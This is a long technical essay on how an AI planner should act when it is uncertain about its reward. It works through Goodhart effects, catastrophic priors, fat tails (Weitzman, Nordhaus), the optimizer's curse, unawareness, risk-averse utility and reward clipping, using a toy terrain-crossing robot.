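Averaging can look reckless even when the scale is not in dispute. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, describes a robot on a row of three squares that can move one square each turn or stay put. Goodharting means pursuing a proxy so hard that the goal it stands for suffers. One candidate reward gives the robot a point for each turn on the left square, and the other gives a point for each turn on the right. If the robot assigns the left reward a probability of 50.1% and the right one 49.9%, the plan with the highest expected reward is to go left and stay there for ever.

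Letting 0.2 percentage points settle everything seems wrong, but Armstrong argues that someone who cares only about the right square would agree to it before she knows which reward the robot will find more probable. Each reward is equally likely to come out ahead. If the robot commits to one square, she has an even chance of collecting a point on nearly every turn, or about 50 points on average over 100 turns. If it shuttles back and forth, it spends half its time in the middle and only a quarter on the right, which gives her about 25. She would therefore choose commitment, and would have a complaint only after learning that the probabilities went against her. The same is true of someone who cares only about the left square.

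The robot commits to one reward in this example because no square is good under both. Armstrong adds two squares, one worth 0.7 under the left reward and 0.5 under the right, and the other the reverse. The robot now chooses the first as a compromise, because its expected reward is 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5, or about 0.60, compared with 0.501 for the left square. If the extra squares are instead worth 1.5 under one reward and −0.1 under the other, the robot chooses the one that favours the left reward and does active harm by the standards of the right.

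Armstrong's defence depends on conditions that resemble the premises of the general argument. The robot must average over the candidate rewards, because following the most likely one is equivalent only in special cases. The rewards must be normalised, or the robot will focus on those that are easy to satisfy or that reach extreme values in unforeseen situations. They must also already account for any diminishing returns. Finally, the true reward must be among the candidates, and the prior must not give it an unfairly low probability. Armstrong expects this last condition to be the hardest to guarantee, because designers tend to write rewards that are too simple, and a prior that favours simplicity makes the true one improbable. The person who prefers the right square agreed to the bargain because she had an even chance of being favoured. She would have no reason to agree if she knew that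 the prior was biased against people like her.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, points out in a comment that the robot in this example cannot learn anything about the true reward. He writes that when a robot can learn about it, committing to the most likely or the expected reward is almost always worse, and Armstrong agrees.

### Where the average is a reasonable guide

Few planners satisfy all four premises exactly, but small failures do little harm in some situations, such as when the stakes are small. If Rob meets gravel that might be worth anything from −3 to 1, the worst case is as bad for him as crossing two extra cells of dirt. Over such a narrow range, it hardly matters whether the rewards are true utilities or approximate ones.

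The case for acting on the average is also stronger when uncertainty is roughly symmetric, because the mean then sits in the middle of the plausible values and does not depend on a rare extreme. It is stronger still when a planner faces many unrelated novelties, because good surprises tend to offset bad ones and the total is likely to be close to its expected value. Even someone who doubts the axioms may accept averaging in that case.

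This argument requires the novelties to be unrelated. Suppose Rob makes 100 choices like the one on the two-route map, and each crossing gains 2 points on average with a standard deviation of 2. The expected total is 200. If he meets 100 different terrains with independent values, the variances add up and the standard deviation of the total is 2 × √100 = 20, so a net loss would be more than ten standard deviations below the mean. If he crosses the same unknown terrain 100 times, every crossing repeats the same error, and the standard deviation is 2 × 100 = 200. With a normal distribution, the chance of a net loss is then about 16%, the same as for a single crossing, and the possible loss is 100 times as large.

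Between these extremes, with n crossings, a standard deviation of σ for each and a correlation of ρ between any two, the standard deviation of the total is

σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the figure for 100 terrains from 20 to about 66. If the reward has one weight per terrain, the rewards from repeated crossings of the same terrain are perfectly correlated. So are the rewards of a thousand robots that start with the same prior and encounter the same lava.

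Symmetry matters because it limits the effect of a small error in the prior. If lava is equally likely to be worth 1 or −3, moving one percentage point of probability from the better value to the worse lowers the mean by 0.04. Moving it to −1,000 instead lowers the mean by about 10. Rob's short route is ahead by only 2, so omitting a −1,000 outcome with a probability of 0.2 per cent would be enough to make him choose the wrong route.

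## How a prior can leave out catastrophes

The argument for acting on the average assumes that the prior expresses everything known about unseen states. If the prior leaves something out, that can change Rob's route, because on the two-route map he crosses if the prior mean for lava is above −3.

Suppose the software gives lava a 1% chance of being worth −1,000, a 1% chance of being worth 998 and a 98% chance of being worth −1, like dirt. The mean is

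0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × 998 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1

The two extremes are equally far from −1, so they cancel, and Rob crosses with a score of −5. Now take away the good extreme and move its 1% to −1:

0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.99 × (−1) = −10.99

The expected utility of the short route drops to −14.99, below the long route's −7, so Rob takes the long route. Nobody has added a penalty for risk, and uncertainty about lava has fallen, from a standard deviation of about 141 to about 99.

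If p is the probability of −1,000, q is the probability of 998 and the rest stays at −1, the mean is −1 − 999(p − q). Rob goes round when

p − q > 2/999, or about 0.2%

If the prior includes no windfall, Rob breaks even when the probability of disaster is about 0.2%. This is the 2 he saves by crossing divided by 999, which is how much worse the disaster is than dirt. For a disaster of −100, the break-even probability is about 2%, and for one of −1,000,000 it is about two in a million. If the prior also includes a windfall as large as the disaster, only the difference between their probabilities matters, so Rob would accept a 10% chance of disaster if he also had a 10% chance of the windfall.

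Establishing that a probability is this small takes many observations. If the software starts with a uniform prior over the share of unfamiliar kinds of terrain that are disastrous, then after n harmless kinds and no disasters it puts the chance that the next kind is disastrous at 1/(n + 2). That chance falls below 2/999 only when n reaches 498. With another standard prior, which favours shares near 0 and 1, it does so when n reaches 249. The decision can therefore still depend on the prior after hundreds of observations.

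### Reasons to expect more bad surprises than good ones

An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what to do about the prior over true rewards, and added that there would obviously be no universal answer. One argument for skewing the prior toward low rewards is that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a change is more likely to make things worse than better.

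Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, built an inference method on this idea. In their main example, Alice sends a household robot to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The robot finds the vase intact in a room where Alice has been moving about. For each candidate reward, the method adds up the probabilities of all the ways Alice could have left the room in this state. Candidates that make the state likely gain support.

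In a made-up example, Alice never breaks the vase if she cares about it and breaks it half the time if she doesn't. If both cases are equally likely at first, an intact vase raises the probability that she cares to 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds. In the experiments, the robot went around the vase and avoided stepping on a toy train. In another test, it had no specified reward, but after finding two apples in a basket, it harvested more.

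The same reasoning applies to Rob himself, because people have carefully built him to work. Unfamiliar ground can damage him in many ways, and hardly any ground could improve him. Lava would be worth 998 only if it were something like Hadfield-Menell's magic carpet.

In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for a more general asymmetry. He claims that human value has several dimensions and that losing just one could make the future worthless. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but doesn't dislike repetition, so it spends the rest of time replaying one ideal experience. As a rough model, suppose total value is the product of ten factors, each at 0.9 of its best level. Perfecting one factor adds 11%, while reducing it to zero loses everything, so a change would have to be nine times as likely to perfect a factor as to destroy it to break even. But Yudkowsky's claim is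 about who or what shapes the whole future, and it gives little guidance on whether a small robot should drive over gravel.

In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong writes the true reward as the proxy plus an error. If every error is as likely as its opposite, the errors average to zero, and the machine maximizes the proxy as if it were certainly correct. But some of those opposite errors are absurd. In his example, a factory's proxy counts straight pieces of metal when the owner wants nails. The opposite error would mean that the owner wants twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails.

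Armstrong therefore adds the knowledge that maximizing the proxy gives less true reward than some default behaviour. This rules out more errors on one side than the other, so the remaining errors no longer cancel, and simply maximizing the proxy is no longer the best plan.

Commenters doubt that this helps much. One points out that it counts only against the plan that maximizes the proxy, and the machine may find a very different plan that scores almost as well and does as much harm. Another gives an example in which the true reward is x + 2y, the proxy is x alone, and x and y share a resource that limits their sum to 20. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, the true reward is 22. Raising x to 10 increases the reward to 30, but raising x to 20 forces y down to 0 and reduces the reward to 20. The machine can't work out where to stop just from knowing that the proxy omits something good, because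 that depends on how much of the shared resource is left.

### Where a downward skew is a mistake

The argument from an arranged world is weaker for things people have had no occasion to arrange or protect. Shah and his co-authors tested this by moving the vase far from any route Alice would sensibly take, but onto the robot's route to its goal. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence either way. The method gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot broke the vase. Lava's value also stays at its prior average because the robot has no evidence about it either way. They add that a robot that didn't know where Alice had started would also consider routes on which she might have broken the vase.

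Shah and colleagues compared their method with two others that discourage change in general. One penalizes any departure from the initial state's features, and the other penalizes making states unreachable. Both saved the distant vase but did badly in other tests. The first method immediately broke the toy train to keep it from changing position. In another test, the train needed a new battery to keep running, but the specified reward mentioned only the purple door. Both methods penalized using up a battery as a side effect, so they let the train stop. The method that inferred Alice's preferences from the room replaced the battery.

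A pessimistic prior for everything unfamiliar has similar drawbacks. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, staying at home is worth 0, and the only route has four dirt cells and one cell of brick, which Rob has never seen. If the software gives brick the skewed prior, the trip scores 10 − 4 − 10.99 = −4.99, and Rob stays at home. He would also stay at home if the unfamiliar cell were wet leaves or a painted line. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their risk-averse planner, which also avoids potentially good things, "like a giant pot of gold".

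A better prior lets the skew depend on what the robot can observe. Suppose one unfamiliar surface in 1,000 is a disaster worth −1,000, and the rest are like dirt. A thermal sensor reads hot on half of the disastrous surfaces and on 1% of the harmless ones. By Bayes's rule, a hot reading raises the probability of disaster to about 4.8%, and a cool reading lowers it to about 0.05%. The break-even probability lies between the two, so Rob drives around hot ground and over cool brick. Someone still has to supply the sensor's figures and the overall rate of disaster, but that is easier than deciding whether novelty itself is dangerous.

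### When the size of the disaster is also uncertain

The calculations so far used a fixed value of −1,000 for the disaster. If the software also assigns probabilities to how bad a disaster could be, the average may have no finite value. This can happen when the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how ordinary learning from data can lead to this problem. He called the result the dismal theorem. Let C be future consumption, with today's level set to 1, and let Y = ln C be its growth. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have little, and Weitzman makes its worth proportional to

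C^(−η) = e^(−ηY)

where η > 0 measures how quickly it rises as people get poorer. Apart from discounting for time, the average of this quantity is the amount of present consumption worth giving up for one more certain unit in the future.

Suppose Y has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. The average is then finite:

E[e^(−ηY)] = exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

Very negative values of Y make e^(−ηY) enormous, but the probability of those values falls faster still.

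In practice, economists have to estimate s from a finite number of observations, n. Weitzman starts with a prior for s proportional to s^(−k), a form that does not depend on the unit of measurement, and updates it on the data. The prediction for the next outcome is a weighted average of normal curves, one for each possible s. The wide curves have little weight, but they supply nearly all the probability far from the centre, where the narrow curves are close to zero. The result is a Student-t distribution, whose density in the far tail falls only as |y|^(−(n + k)).

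The expected value of an extra unit is this density multiplied by e^(η|y|) and summed over all the bad outcomes. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the sum is infinite for every finite n. If η, the aversion to poverty, is greater than 1, expected utility is also minus infinity.

Far from the centre, the product shrinks until |y| is about (n + k)/η, then grows without limit. With η = 2 and n + k = 100, it starts to grow near |y| = 50, where consumption is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², of today's level. More data moves this turning point further out but never removes it. But the infinity in this case comes entirely from outcomes in which the whole world lives on far less than a cent, so it is hard to take as a literal guide to policy.

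Weitzman does not take it literally either. To get a finite answer, he introduces a parameter for the value of avoiding the end of civilization, similar to the value of a statistical life in health economics. The policy recommendation then depends heavily on that parameter. He argues more broadly that vague probabilities of catastrophe are a reason to give the tail more attention, because vagueness fattens it. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to these simple basic ideas than to the technicalities.

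The theorem doesn't apply directly to Rob. A Student-t distribution is symmetric, so if it described lava's value itself and were centred on −1, its mean would be −1 unless its tails were so fat that it had no mean, and Rob would cross. In Weitzman's model, the asymmetry comes from the utility function, which turns equal rises and falls in Y into unequal gains and losses. A planner that averages rewards directly gets an infinite expected loss only if the tail of losses is fat enough and no equally fat tail of gains offsets it.

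Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that lava is disastrous, and that a disaster costs more than x points with probability 100/x, for any x above 100. If the software caps losses at D points, the expected loss is

0.001 × 100 × (1 + ln(D/100))

With a cap of a million, the expected loss is about 1.0. Rob saves 2 points by crossing, so he crosses. With a cap above about 18 billion, the expected loss is more than 2, so he goes round. With no cap, the expected loss is infinite. The decision depends on a limit that the designer may have set only to stop the program from overflowing.

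### Nordhaus's reply and the problem of tiny probabilities

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, calls this behaviour strong tail dominance. He illustrates it with building codes for earthquakes. A planner might consider the worst earthquake expected in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. The required distance from the fault usually levels off, but under strong tail dominance it keeps growing, and no policy is best.

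Nordhaus objects that the dismal theorem needs two strong conditions, so a fat tail alone is not enough. Utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail must be fat enough that probability falls more slowly than the harm grows. In his simplified version, the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to c^k and utility is proportional to −c^(1 − α), so expected utility depends on their product, −c^(k + 1 − α). With k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, the product is constant and expected utility is finite. With k = 1 and α = 3.5, the product is −c^(−1.5) and expected utility is minus infinity.

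Nordhaus also finds the condition on utility implausible. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If extinction has infinitely negative utility, the world should pay even when the probability of a strike is 10^(−1,000,000). He thinks that societies in fact tolerate a tiny probability of ruin when preventing it is enormously expensive.

To estimate the shape of the tail, he examined economic output in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The larger declines followed a power law with an exponent of about 4.2, or about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%. He calculated that an exponent of 3 would produce an infinite result only if risk aversion (α) were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. This is reasonable evidence about wars and depressions in single countries, but weaker evidence about a kind of global catastrophe that has never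 happened. The estimate for the worst declines also rests on few cases, some of which are overlapping periods in the same country.

Nordhaus's most useful point for a planner is that the theorem does not compare policies. A catastrophic tail matters to a decision only if the options affect it differently. If both of Rob's routes crossed one cell of lava, the value of lava would cancel out of the comparison, and he should take the shorter route however bad lava might be.

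In most decisions, the options differ in their unlikely, extreme outcomes, so a planner that averages can end up basing all these decisions on tiny probabilities. If the loss is 2 trillion points, a probability of one in a trillion balances the 2 points Rob saves by crossing. But nobody can rule out a comparable disaster on the long route, perhaps from a sinkhole under the dirt. The decision then depends on which disaster is more likely, and no one can measure either probability. A bound on utility would limit the problem, but the planner's designer would have to choose the bound. This is a reason to distrust the precise average when unlikely disasters dominate it, but it doesn't justify giving them zero probability, as a prior does when it leaves them out.

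### How choosing the best option magnifies errors

Errors in a prior do more harm than their typical size suggests, because the planner picks the option that looks best. Suppose 100 options are all worth 0, and the planner's score for each includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The scores average about 0, but the highest is typically about 2.5. A planner that trusts the scores chooses that option, expects about 2.5 and gets 0. Each score is unbiased, so the disappointment comes entirely from choosing the highest. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse.

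Suppose Rob has 100 possible shortcuts, each across a different unfamiliar terrain. Every terrain has a true value of −4, slightly too bad to be worth crossing, and the software's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. With one shortcut, the estimate would be more than 1 too high about 16% of the time, and Rob would cross by mistake. With 100, he is practically certain to cross one. He picks the terrain that the software overestimates most, which he expects to be worth about −1.5.

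A correct prior removes this bias. If the true values of the options vary around 0 with variance τ², and the noise in the scores has variance 1, the Bayesian estimate is

score × τ²/(τ² + 1)

With τ = 1, this halves every score, and the halved score is right on average even for the winning option. With τ = 0, every estimate is 0, which is correct when all 100 options are worthless. But if the software uses τ = 3 when all the options are worthless, it multiplies each score by 0.9 and still estimates the winner's value at about 2.3.

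The shape of the error distribution matters as well as the size of the errors. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online analysis, models an option's score as the sum of its true value and an independent error. Suppose the score is 10. If both parts have standard normal distributions, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 9 million times as likely as a value of 1 and an error of 9, so choosing a high score still gets some true value. If both densities instead fall as x⁻³ above 1, the uneven split is about 21 times as likely as the even one, so a high score usually comes from one part alone. When the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the values, that part is nearly always the error. In the limit of increasingly high scores, the chosen option is no better on average than one picked at random.

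El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that selecting by an imperfect measure can even be harmful. They study a true goal that varies uniformly between 0 and 1 and a measure that adds a power-law error to it. As selection becomes stricter, the average value of the goal first rises and then drops sharply. They estimate that with errors like these, even a measure with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal can be unsafe for selecting a group smaller than the top 14%.

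Both analyses mostly assume that the error is independent of the true value. A forgotten catastrophe breaks that assumption, because the estimate is far too high where the true value is very low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also consider a worst case in which the distribution of the error depends on the goal. The error still averages zero at every level of the goal, but strict enough selection can drive the goal's expected value towards minus infinity.

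### When the truth is not among the candidates

Nobody can guarantee a correct prior, even if one would solve the problem. Abram Demski makes this objection in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to Armstrong's proposal to deal with flawed proxies by averaging over many possible goals. Demski accepts that maximizing expected value would be right if the distribution captured someone's precise uncertainty. But the prior in a real program can at best be good enough, and it is unclear what would make it so.

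Many guarantees for Bayesian learning require realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses. Demski doubts the assumption can hold for a machine in the real world, because the machine is a small part of that world and cannot contain a complete description of it. Without realizability, the machine's beliefs may never settle, however much evidence it gets.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* uses a uniform prior from −9 to 9 in its experiments. This prior gives a value of −1,000 a probability of zero, which Bayes's rule can never raise. If lava were that bad, no answer from the designer could lead the program to that value, and it would report −9, the nearest value it could represent.

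Demski argues that broadening the prior to give every plausible candidate some weight doesn't guarantee each one a share of the outcome, because a candidate's weight only sets the rate at which the planner trades it off against the others. If the true reward has a weight of 0.4, the planner still favors a plan that lowers it by 100 points and raises all the other candidates by 70, because the expected gain of 0.6 × 70 = 42 exceeds the expected loss of 0.4 × 100 = 40. Only a weight above one half guarantees the true reward any influence on the plan, and even that assumes the possible gains and losses are of similar size.

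Demski notes that the situation is probably less bleak. Candidates are weighted by how well they fit the same evidence, so they should agree about a good deal, and a plan that is terrible under one is likely to be poor under others. A commenter adds that the true reward may fall steeply when some key variable is lost, and the average would then reflect that loss. Both points help most in familiar situations. The candidates share no evidence about lava, and the steep fall protects Rob only if the prior includes it.

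Demski instead suggests calibration, which means checking estimates against outcomes and correcting systematic errors. If Rob's software kept predicting −1 for new terrains that turned out to be worth −4, it would learn to lower its predictions. Demski acknowledges that this does not work for extreme values that a machine has rarely encountered. A robot that has crossed 50 harmless terrains can be well calibrated about all of them and still have no information about a terrain that would destroy it.

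### Features nobody has thought of

Even a prior that includes every value lava could have requires a feature that represents lava, with an unknown weight. A designer may also fail to think of a feature, and then that feature has no weight and no prior average.

Suppose some of the grass on Rob's map grows over an old burial ground, and Alice would be horrified to find tyre tracks there. Nothing in the software represents burial grounds, so these cells score −3 like any other grass. That score leaves out the burial ground instead of averaging over how much Alice might mind tracks on it, which has the same effect as assigning zero probability to her minding. Making the priors on the existing weights wider or more pessimistic would not single out these cells, because the software's features don't distinguish them from other grass.

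The colour-sensing robot that Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors warned about falls between these two cases, because it detects something about lava but has no feature for it. In the harder of their experiments, the robot received each terrain as 50 numbers, none designed to indicate lava. Software with a prior over the weights on those numbers can compute an average score for a lava cell, but the score depends on how the numbers happen to encode lava.

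Decision theorists call the lack of a concept "unawareness", to distinguish it from uncertainty about a possibility one has already considered. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that when someone discovers a new possibility, the old ones should keep their relative probabilities, a rule they call reverse Bayesianism. If Rob's software gives an unfamiliar dark patch a 0.6 probability of being mud and a 0.4 probability of being rock, and then adds molten rock as a possibility with probability 0.1, the first two should fall to 0.54 and 0.36.

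This rule preserves the ratio of 3 to 2 but does not determine the new possibility's probability or value. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson dispute the rule because a discovery can change how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other. Learning that the ground may be molten suggests that the area is volcanic, which should make solid rock more likely relative to mud.

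Someone can also be aware that there are possibilities she has not thought of. Steele and Stefánsson discuss how such a person should reason before she knows what they are. One option is to reserve some probability for a catch-all, a hypothesis that something else is true. But a planner that averages needs a value for the catch-all as well as a probability. If Rob's software reserves 1% for it and gives the other 99% a value of −1, Rob goes round whenever the catch-all is worth less than −201, because

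0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−201) = −3

The model cannot derive the catch-all's value, because by definition it does not describe what the catch-all contains. A company with many robots could instead use the average outcome of their earlier surprises. It would learn something about ordinary surprises, but the average would leave out lava if none of the robots had met it yet.

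## How the shape of the objective changes the choice

The calculations so far gave every point of reward the same importance, so a loss of 100 points was ten times as bad as a loss of 10. For Alice, the larger loss may be worse than that. If Rob delivers parcels, a short delay matters little to her, but a long one may lose her the customer. Her utility is then a concave function of the reward, so each further point lost lowers it by more than the one before. A planner that maximizes the expected value of a concave utility prefers a certain reward to a gamble with the same average, so it is cautious without any extra rule about risk.

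### What a gamble is worth

A gamble's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed reward that the agent considers exactly as good. It is easy to calculate for exponential utility,

u(x) = −e^(−ax)

where x is a route's total reward and a > 0 measures aversion to risk. The utility is always negative, and it climbs towards zero more and more slowly as x increases. The certain amount with the same utility as a gamble X is

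CE = −(1/a) ln E[e^(−aX)]

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin flip for $100 or nothing, with *a* set at 0.01 per dollar. The expectation of e^(−*a* × payoff) is 0.5 × e⁻¹ + 0.5 = 0.684, so the flip is worth about $38, compared with its average payoff of $50.

The formula becomes simpler if X has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expectation then multiplies e^(−ax) by the normal density and adds up the results over all x. The derivation in *Mean-Variance Utility* combines the two exponents by completing the square:

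−ax − (x − μ)²/(2σ²) = −(x − μ + aσ²)²/(2σ²) − aμ + a²σ²/2

The first term on the right belongs to a normal curve of the same width, centred on μ − aσ², so the total probability under it is still one. The other two terms do not depend on x. The expectation is therefore exp(−aμ + a²σ²/2), and

CE = μ − aσ²/2

This penalty for variance counts risk only once, because x is a reward that the curve then converts into a utility. The coin flip's payoff isn't normally distributed, but the formula still gives 50 − 0.01 × 2,500/2 = $37.50, close to the exact figure.

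Suppose lava's value has a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. The short route then has a mean of −5 and the same standard deviation, so its certainty equivalent is −5 − 2a. The long route is worth −7 for certain. With the prior mean unchanged, Rob crosses the lava if a is below 1, is indifferent if a is 1, and takes the detour if a is above 1.

The four dirt cells on the short route lower its certainty equivalent by 4. The reward Rob has already collected adds the same amount to every route's certainty equivalent, so having collected more doesn't make him take more risks. Economists call this property constant absolute risk aversion.

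Exponential utility also penalizes one repeated risk more than many separate risks. Suppose Rob has to plan 100 choices like this one in advance, with a = 0.1. If each involves a different terrain with an independent value, every crossing saves 2 points on average and has a penalty of 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.2, so he crosses all 100. If the terrain is the same each time, k crossings save 2k points on average, but the standard deviation is also 2k, so the penalty is 0.2k². The average saving minus the penalty is largest at k = 5, so Rob crosses five times and takes the long route the other 95 times.

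### Linear and convex objectives

As *a* approaches zero, the variance penalty disappears and the certainty equivalent becomes the mean, which is the linear objective used in the earlier calculations.

A convex objective, in which each point is worth more than the last, rewards variance. With u(x) = e^(bx) and b > 0, the certainty equivalent is μ + bσ²/2. Suppose lava has a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2. The short route then has a mean of −8 and is the worse choice on average. Its certainty equivalent is −8 + 2b, so Rob crosses whenever b is above 0.5. A designer could create such an objective by accident, for example by giving a bonus only for exceptionally fast deliveries.

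### Slight concavity and rare extremes

The curvature needed to keep Rob off the lava depends on how uncertain the lava's value is. Going round loses him 2 points on average, so for a normal distribution the break-even curvature is a = 4/σ², which falls quickly as the standard deviation σ grows.

The symmetric prior from the previous section has a 1% chance of −1,000 and a 1% chance of 998. Its mean is −1 and its standard deviation is about 141, so the break-even point is roughly a = 0.0002. A utility function with so little curvature is almost straight over the range of ordinary routes, but the curvature is still enough to make Rob go round.

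At a = 0.01, the exact certainty equivalent of this lava cell is about −540. The normal formula gives about −101, because it uses only the mean and variance, and nearly all the harm here comes from one rare outcome.

Extreme gains and losses no longer cancel, because exponential utility limits how much a gain can count but not how much a loss can. A 50% chance of a prize, with nothing otherwise, is never worth more than (ln 2)/a, however large the prize. At a = 0.01 per dollar, that is $69, even for a trillion-dollar prize. If lava's value had a Student-t distribution, which has fat tails, the expected exponential utility would be minus infinity for any positive a, as in Weitzman's model, and Rob would never cross. A utility function that responds to catastrophe can therefore also let tiny probabilities of extreme losses decide the choice.

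### Floors and ceilings

A floor gives every outcome below some point the same lowest score, and a ceiling gives every outcome above some point the same highest score. A reward that is flat up to some point and then rises is convex, so a floor encourages gambling, while a ceiling makes the reward concave and discourages it.

The table shows how a floor of −10 and a ceiling of 0 affect the average value of a lava cell under the symmetric and skewed priors. The skewed prior has the same 1% chance of −1,000 as the symmetric one, but no chance of a windfall. Rob crosses if the average is above −3.

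| Limits on a cell's value | Skewed prior | Symmetric prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10.99, goes round | −1, crosses |
| Floor of −10 | −1.09, crosses | 8.90, crosses |
| Ceiling of 0 | −10.99, goes round | −10.98, goes round |
| Both | −1.09, crosses | −1.08, crosses |

Under the skewed prior, the catastrophic tail was Rob's only reason to go round the lava. The floor removes that tail, and any floor above −201 is enough to change his route. Under the symmetric prior, the floor leaves a possible windfall with nothing to offset it, so Rob would drive well out of his way to reach lava. The ceiling removes the possible windfall but leaves the disaster, and any ceiling below 798 makes him go round. With both limits in place, he crosses, because the disaster now counts for only 10 points.

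Whether a floor is a mistake depends on how bad the outcome really is. If the only harm lava can do is destroy Rob, and Alice can replace him for the equivalent of ten dirt cells, then −10 is the true value and −1,000 was an exaggeration. If a burning robot can set fire to the house, the floor leaves out most of the harm.

Programmers often add such limits for numerical convenience. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, clipped all its rewards to between −1 and 1 so that the same training settings would work for every game. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that clipping changes the objective from the sum of the rewards to something closer to their frequency. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points and a pellet is worth 25, but after clipping both count as 1, and the program showed no preference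 for ghosts. When van Hasselt and colleagues replaced the clipping with a method that rescales values during learning, the program hunted ghosts and scored higher.

Clipping sometimes helped. In Time Pilot, the unclipped program targeted a mothership to reach the next level quickly, while the clipped one shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to both programs looking only about a dozen seconds ahead. Over 57 games, the median difference between the two methods was 0.4%.

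Atari games contain nothing like a 1% chance of ruin, so these results don't measure how much harm clipping can do. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes that a clipped agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from one of 1,000. Clipping also hides the size of losses. On Rob's map, the clipping used for DQN would turn −1,000 into −1, the value of a dirt cell. The skewed prior would then average exactly −1, so Rob would cross.

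### Diminishing returns and rival rewards

Diminishing returns also affect how a planner divides its effort between candidate rewards. Armstrong's robot on three squares, which gave the left square a 50.1% chance of being the one that mattered, went left and stayed there forever. In a variant, the reward for a square the robot has already visited n times is 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. Armstrong shows that the best plan then returns to both candidate squares infinitely often, for any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 and any discount rate on future rewards.

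After ten visits to the left square, the next visit has an expected reward of 0.501/3.3, or about 0.15, using natural logarithms. A first visit to the right square has an expected reward of 0.499. Crossing over wastes a turn in the middle, but the expected reward for staying keeps falling towards zero, so crossing eventually becomes the better choice.

The guarantee can be very weak in practice. If the robot is 99% sure of the left square, a first visit to the right has an expected value of 0.01. The nth visit to the left has an expected value of 0.99/(1 + ln n), which stays above 0.01 until n reaches about 4 × 10⁴². Returns that diminish this slowly protect the less likely reward only when it is nearly as likely as the other.

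Faster diminishing returns change the choice more. In an earlier post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong imagines a machine with 1,000 units of effort to spend. People certainly care about five variables and also care about 100 out of another 1,000, but which 100 is unknown to the machine. Spending 200 units on a variable raises it to about 14, which fits a square-root rule.

A machine that pursues only the five known variables spends 200 units on each, for a total value of about 71. Under the square-root rule, a machine that also accounts for the others' 10% chance of mattering should spend about 67 units on each known variable and 0.67 on each uncertain one. Two thirds of its effort goes to variables that probably don't matter, but the expected total rises to about 122. The uncertain variables change the plan only because returns diminish. If returns were linear, the machine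 would spend everything on the known variables, because each unit there is ten times as likely to do good.

Armstrong also considers a version in which value is the lowest level among the variables people care about, so neglecting any one of them keeps value low however high the others are. He makes some of the uncertain variables take 40 times the resources to raise. When there are few of these harder variables, the machine mostly neglects them, which works only if none of them matters. When there are 40, the chance that at least one matters is about 99%, and the machine raises all 1,005 variables together. It is still maximizing an average over its uncertainty, but it acts cautiously because it was given an objective in which value is fragile.

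These results depend on knowing how quickly returns diminish. A commenter on Armstrong's later post doubts that a machine could infer the rate accurately, and adds that candidate objectives whose returns diminish slowly would dominate an average over several possible rates. Armstrong proposes rescaling the candidates, which brings back the problem of choosing a common scale.

### Valuable, necessary and disastrous variables

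Armstrong thinks people fear single-minded optimization because they know their values are not linear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would not be as good as one with both. His 2021 post *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* represents such values by combining three kinds of variable. Some are valuable in proportion to their level. Others, such as the existence of conscious minds, are necessary, and if any one of them is lost, everything valuable becomes worthless. Variables of the third kind, such as a measure on which suffering is negative, are disastrous when they fall below zero.

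Let x stand for a valuable variable, y for a necessary one and z for a potentially disastrous one. If the machine knew which variables belonged in each class, it would maximize

U = (sum of the x's) × (1 if every y is positive, otherwise 0) − (sum of e^(−z) over the z's)

The last term is exponential utility with a = 1, so this part of the objective is sharply concave.

The machine does not know exactly which variables matter. It has N₁ candidates for the valuable class, of which n₁ really belong, and likewise N₂ and n₂ for the necessary class and N₃ and n₃ for the disastrous one. Every selection is equally likely. A particular candidate appears in C(N − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible selections from its class, where C counts the ways to choose. That is a fraction n/N of them, and the average over all selections follows:

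- A valuable candidate at level x contributes (n₁/N₁)x, as long as every candidate for the necessary class is positive.
- If one candidate for the necessary class falls from positive to zero or below, the valuable part disappears in a fraction n₂/N₂ of selections, so its average is multiplied by 1 − n₂/N₂.
- A disastrous candidate at level z contributes −(n₃/N₃)e^(−z).

The post has a wrong index in the formula for U and wrongly describes the second effect as a move from negative to positive. A commenter pointed out both errors, and this report corrects them.

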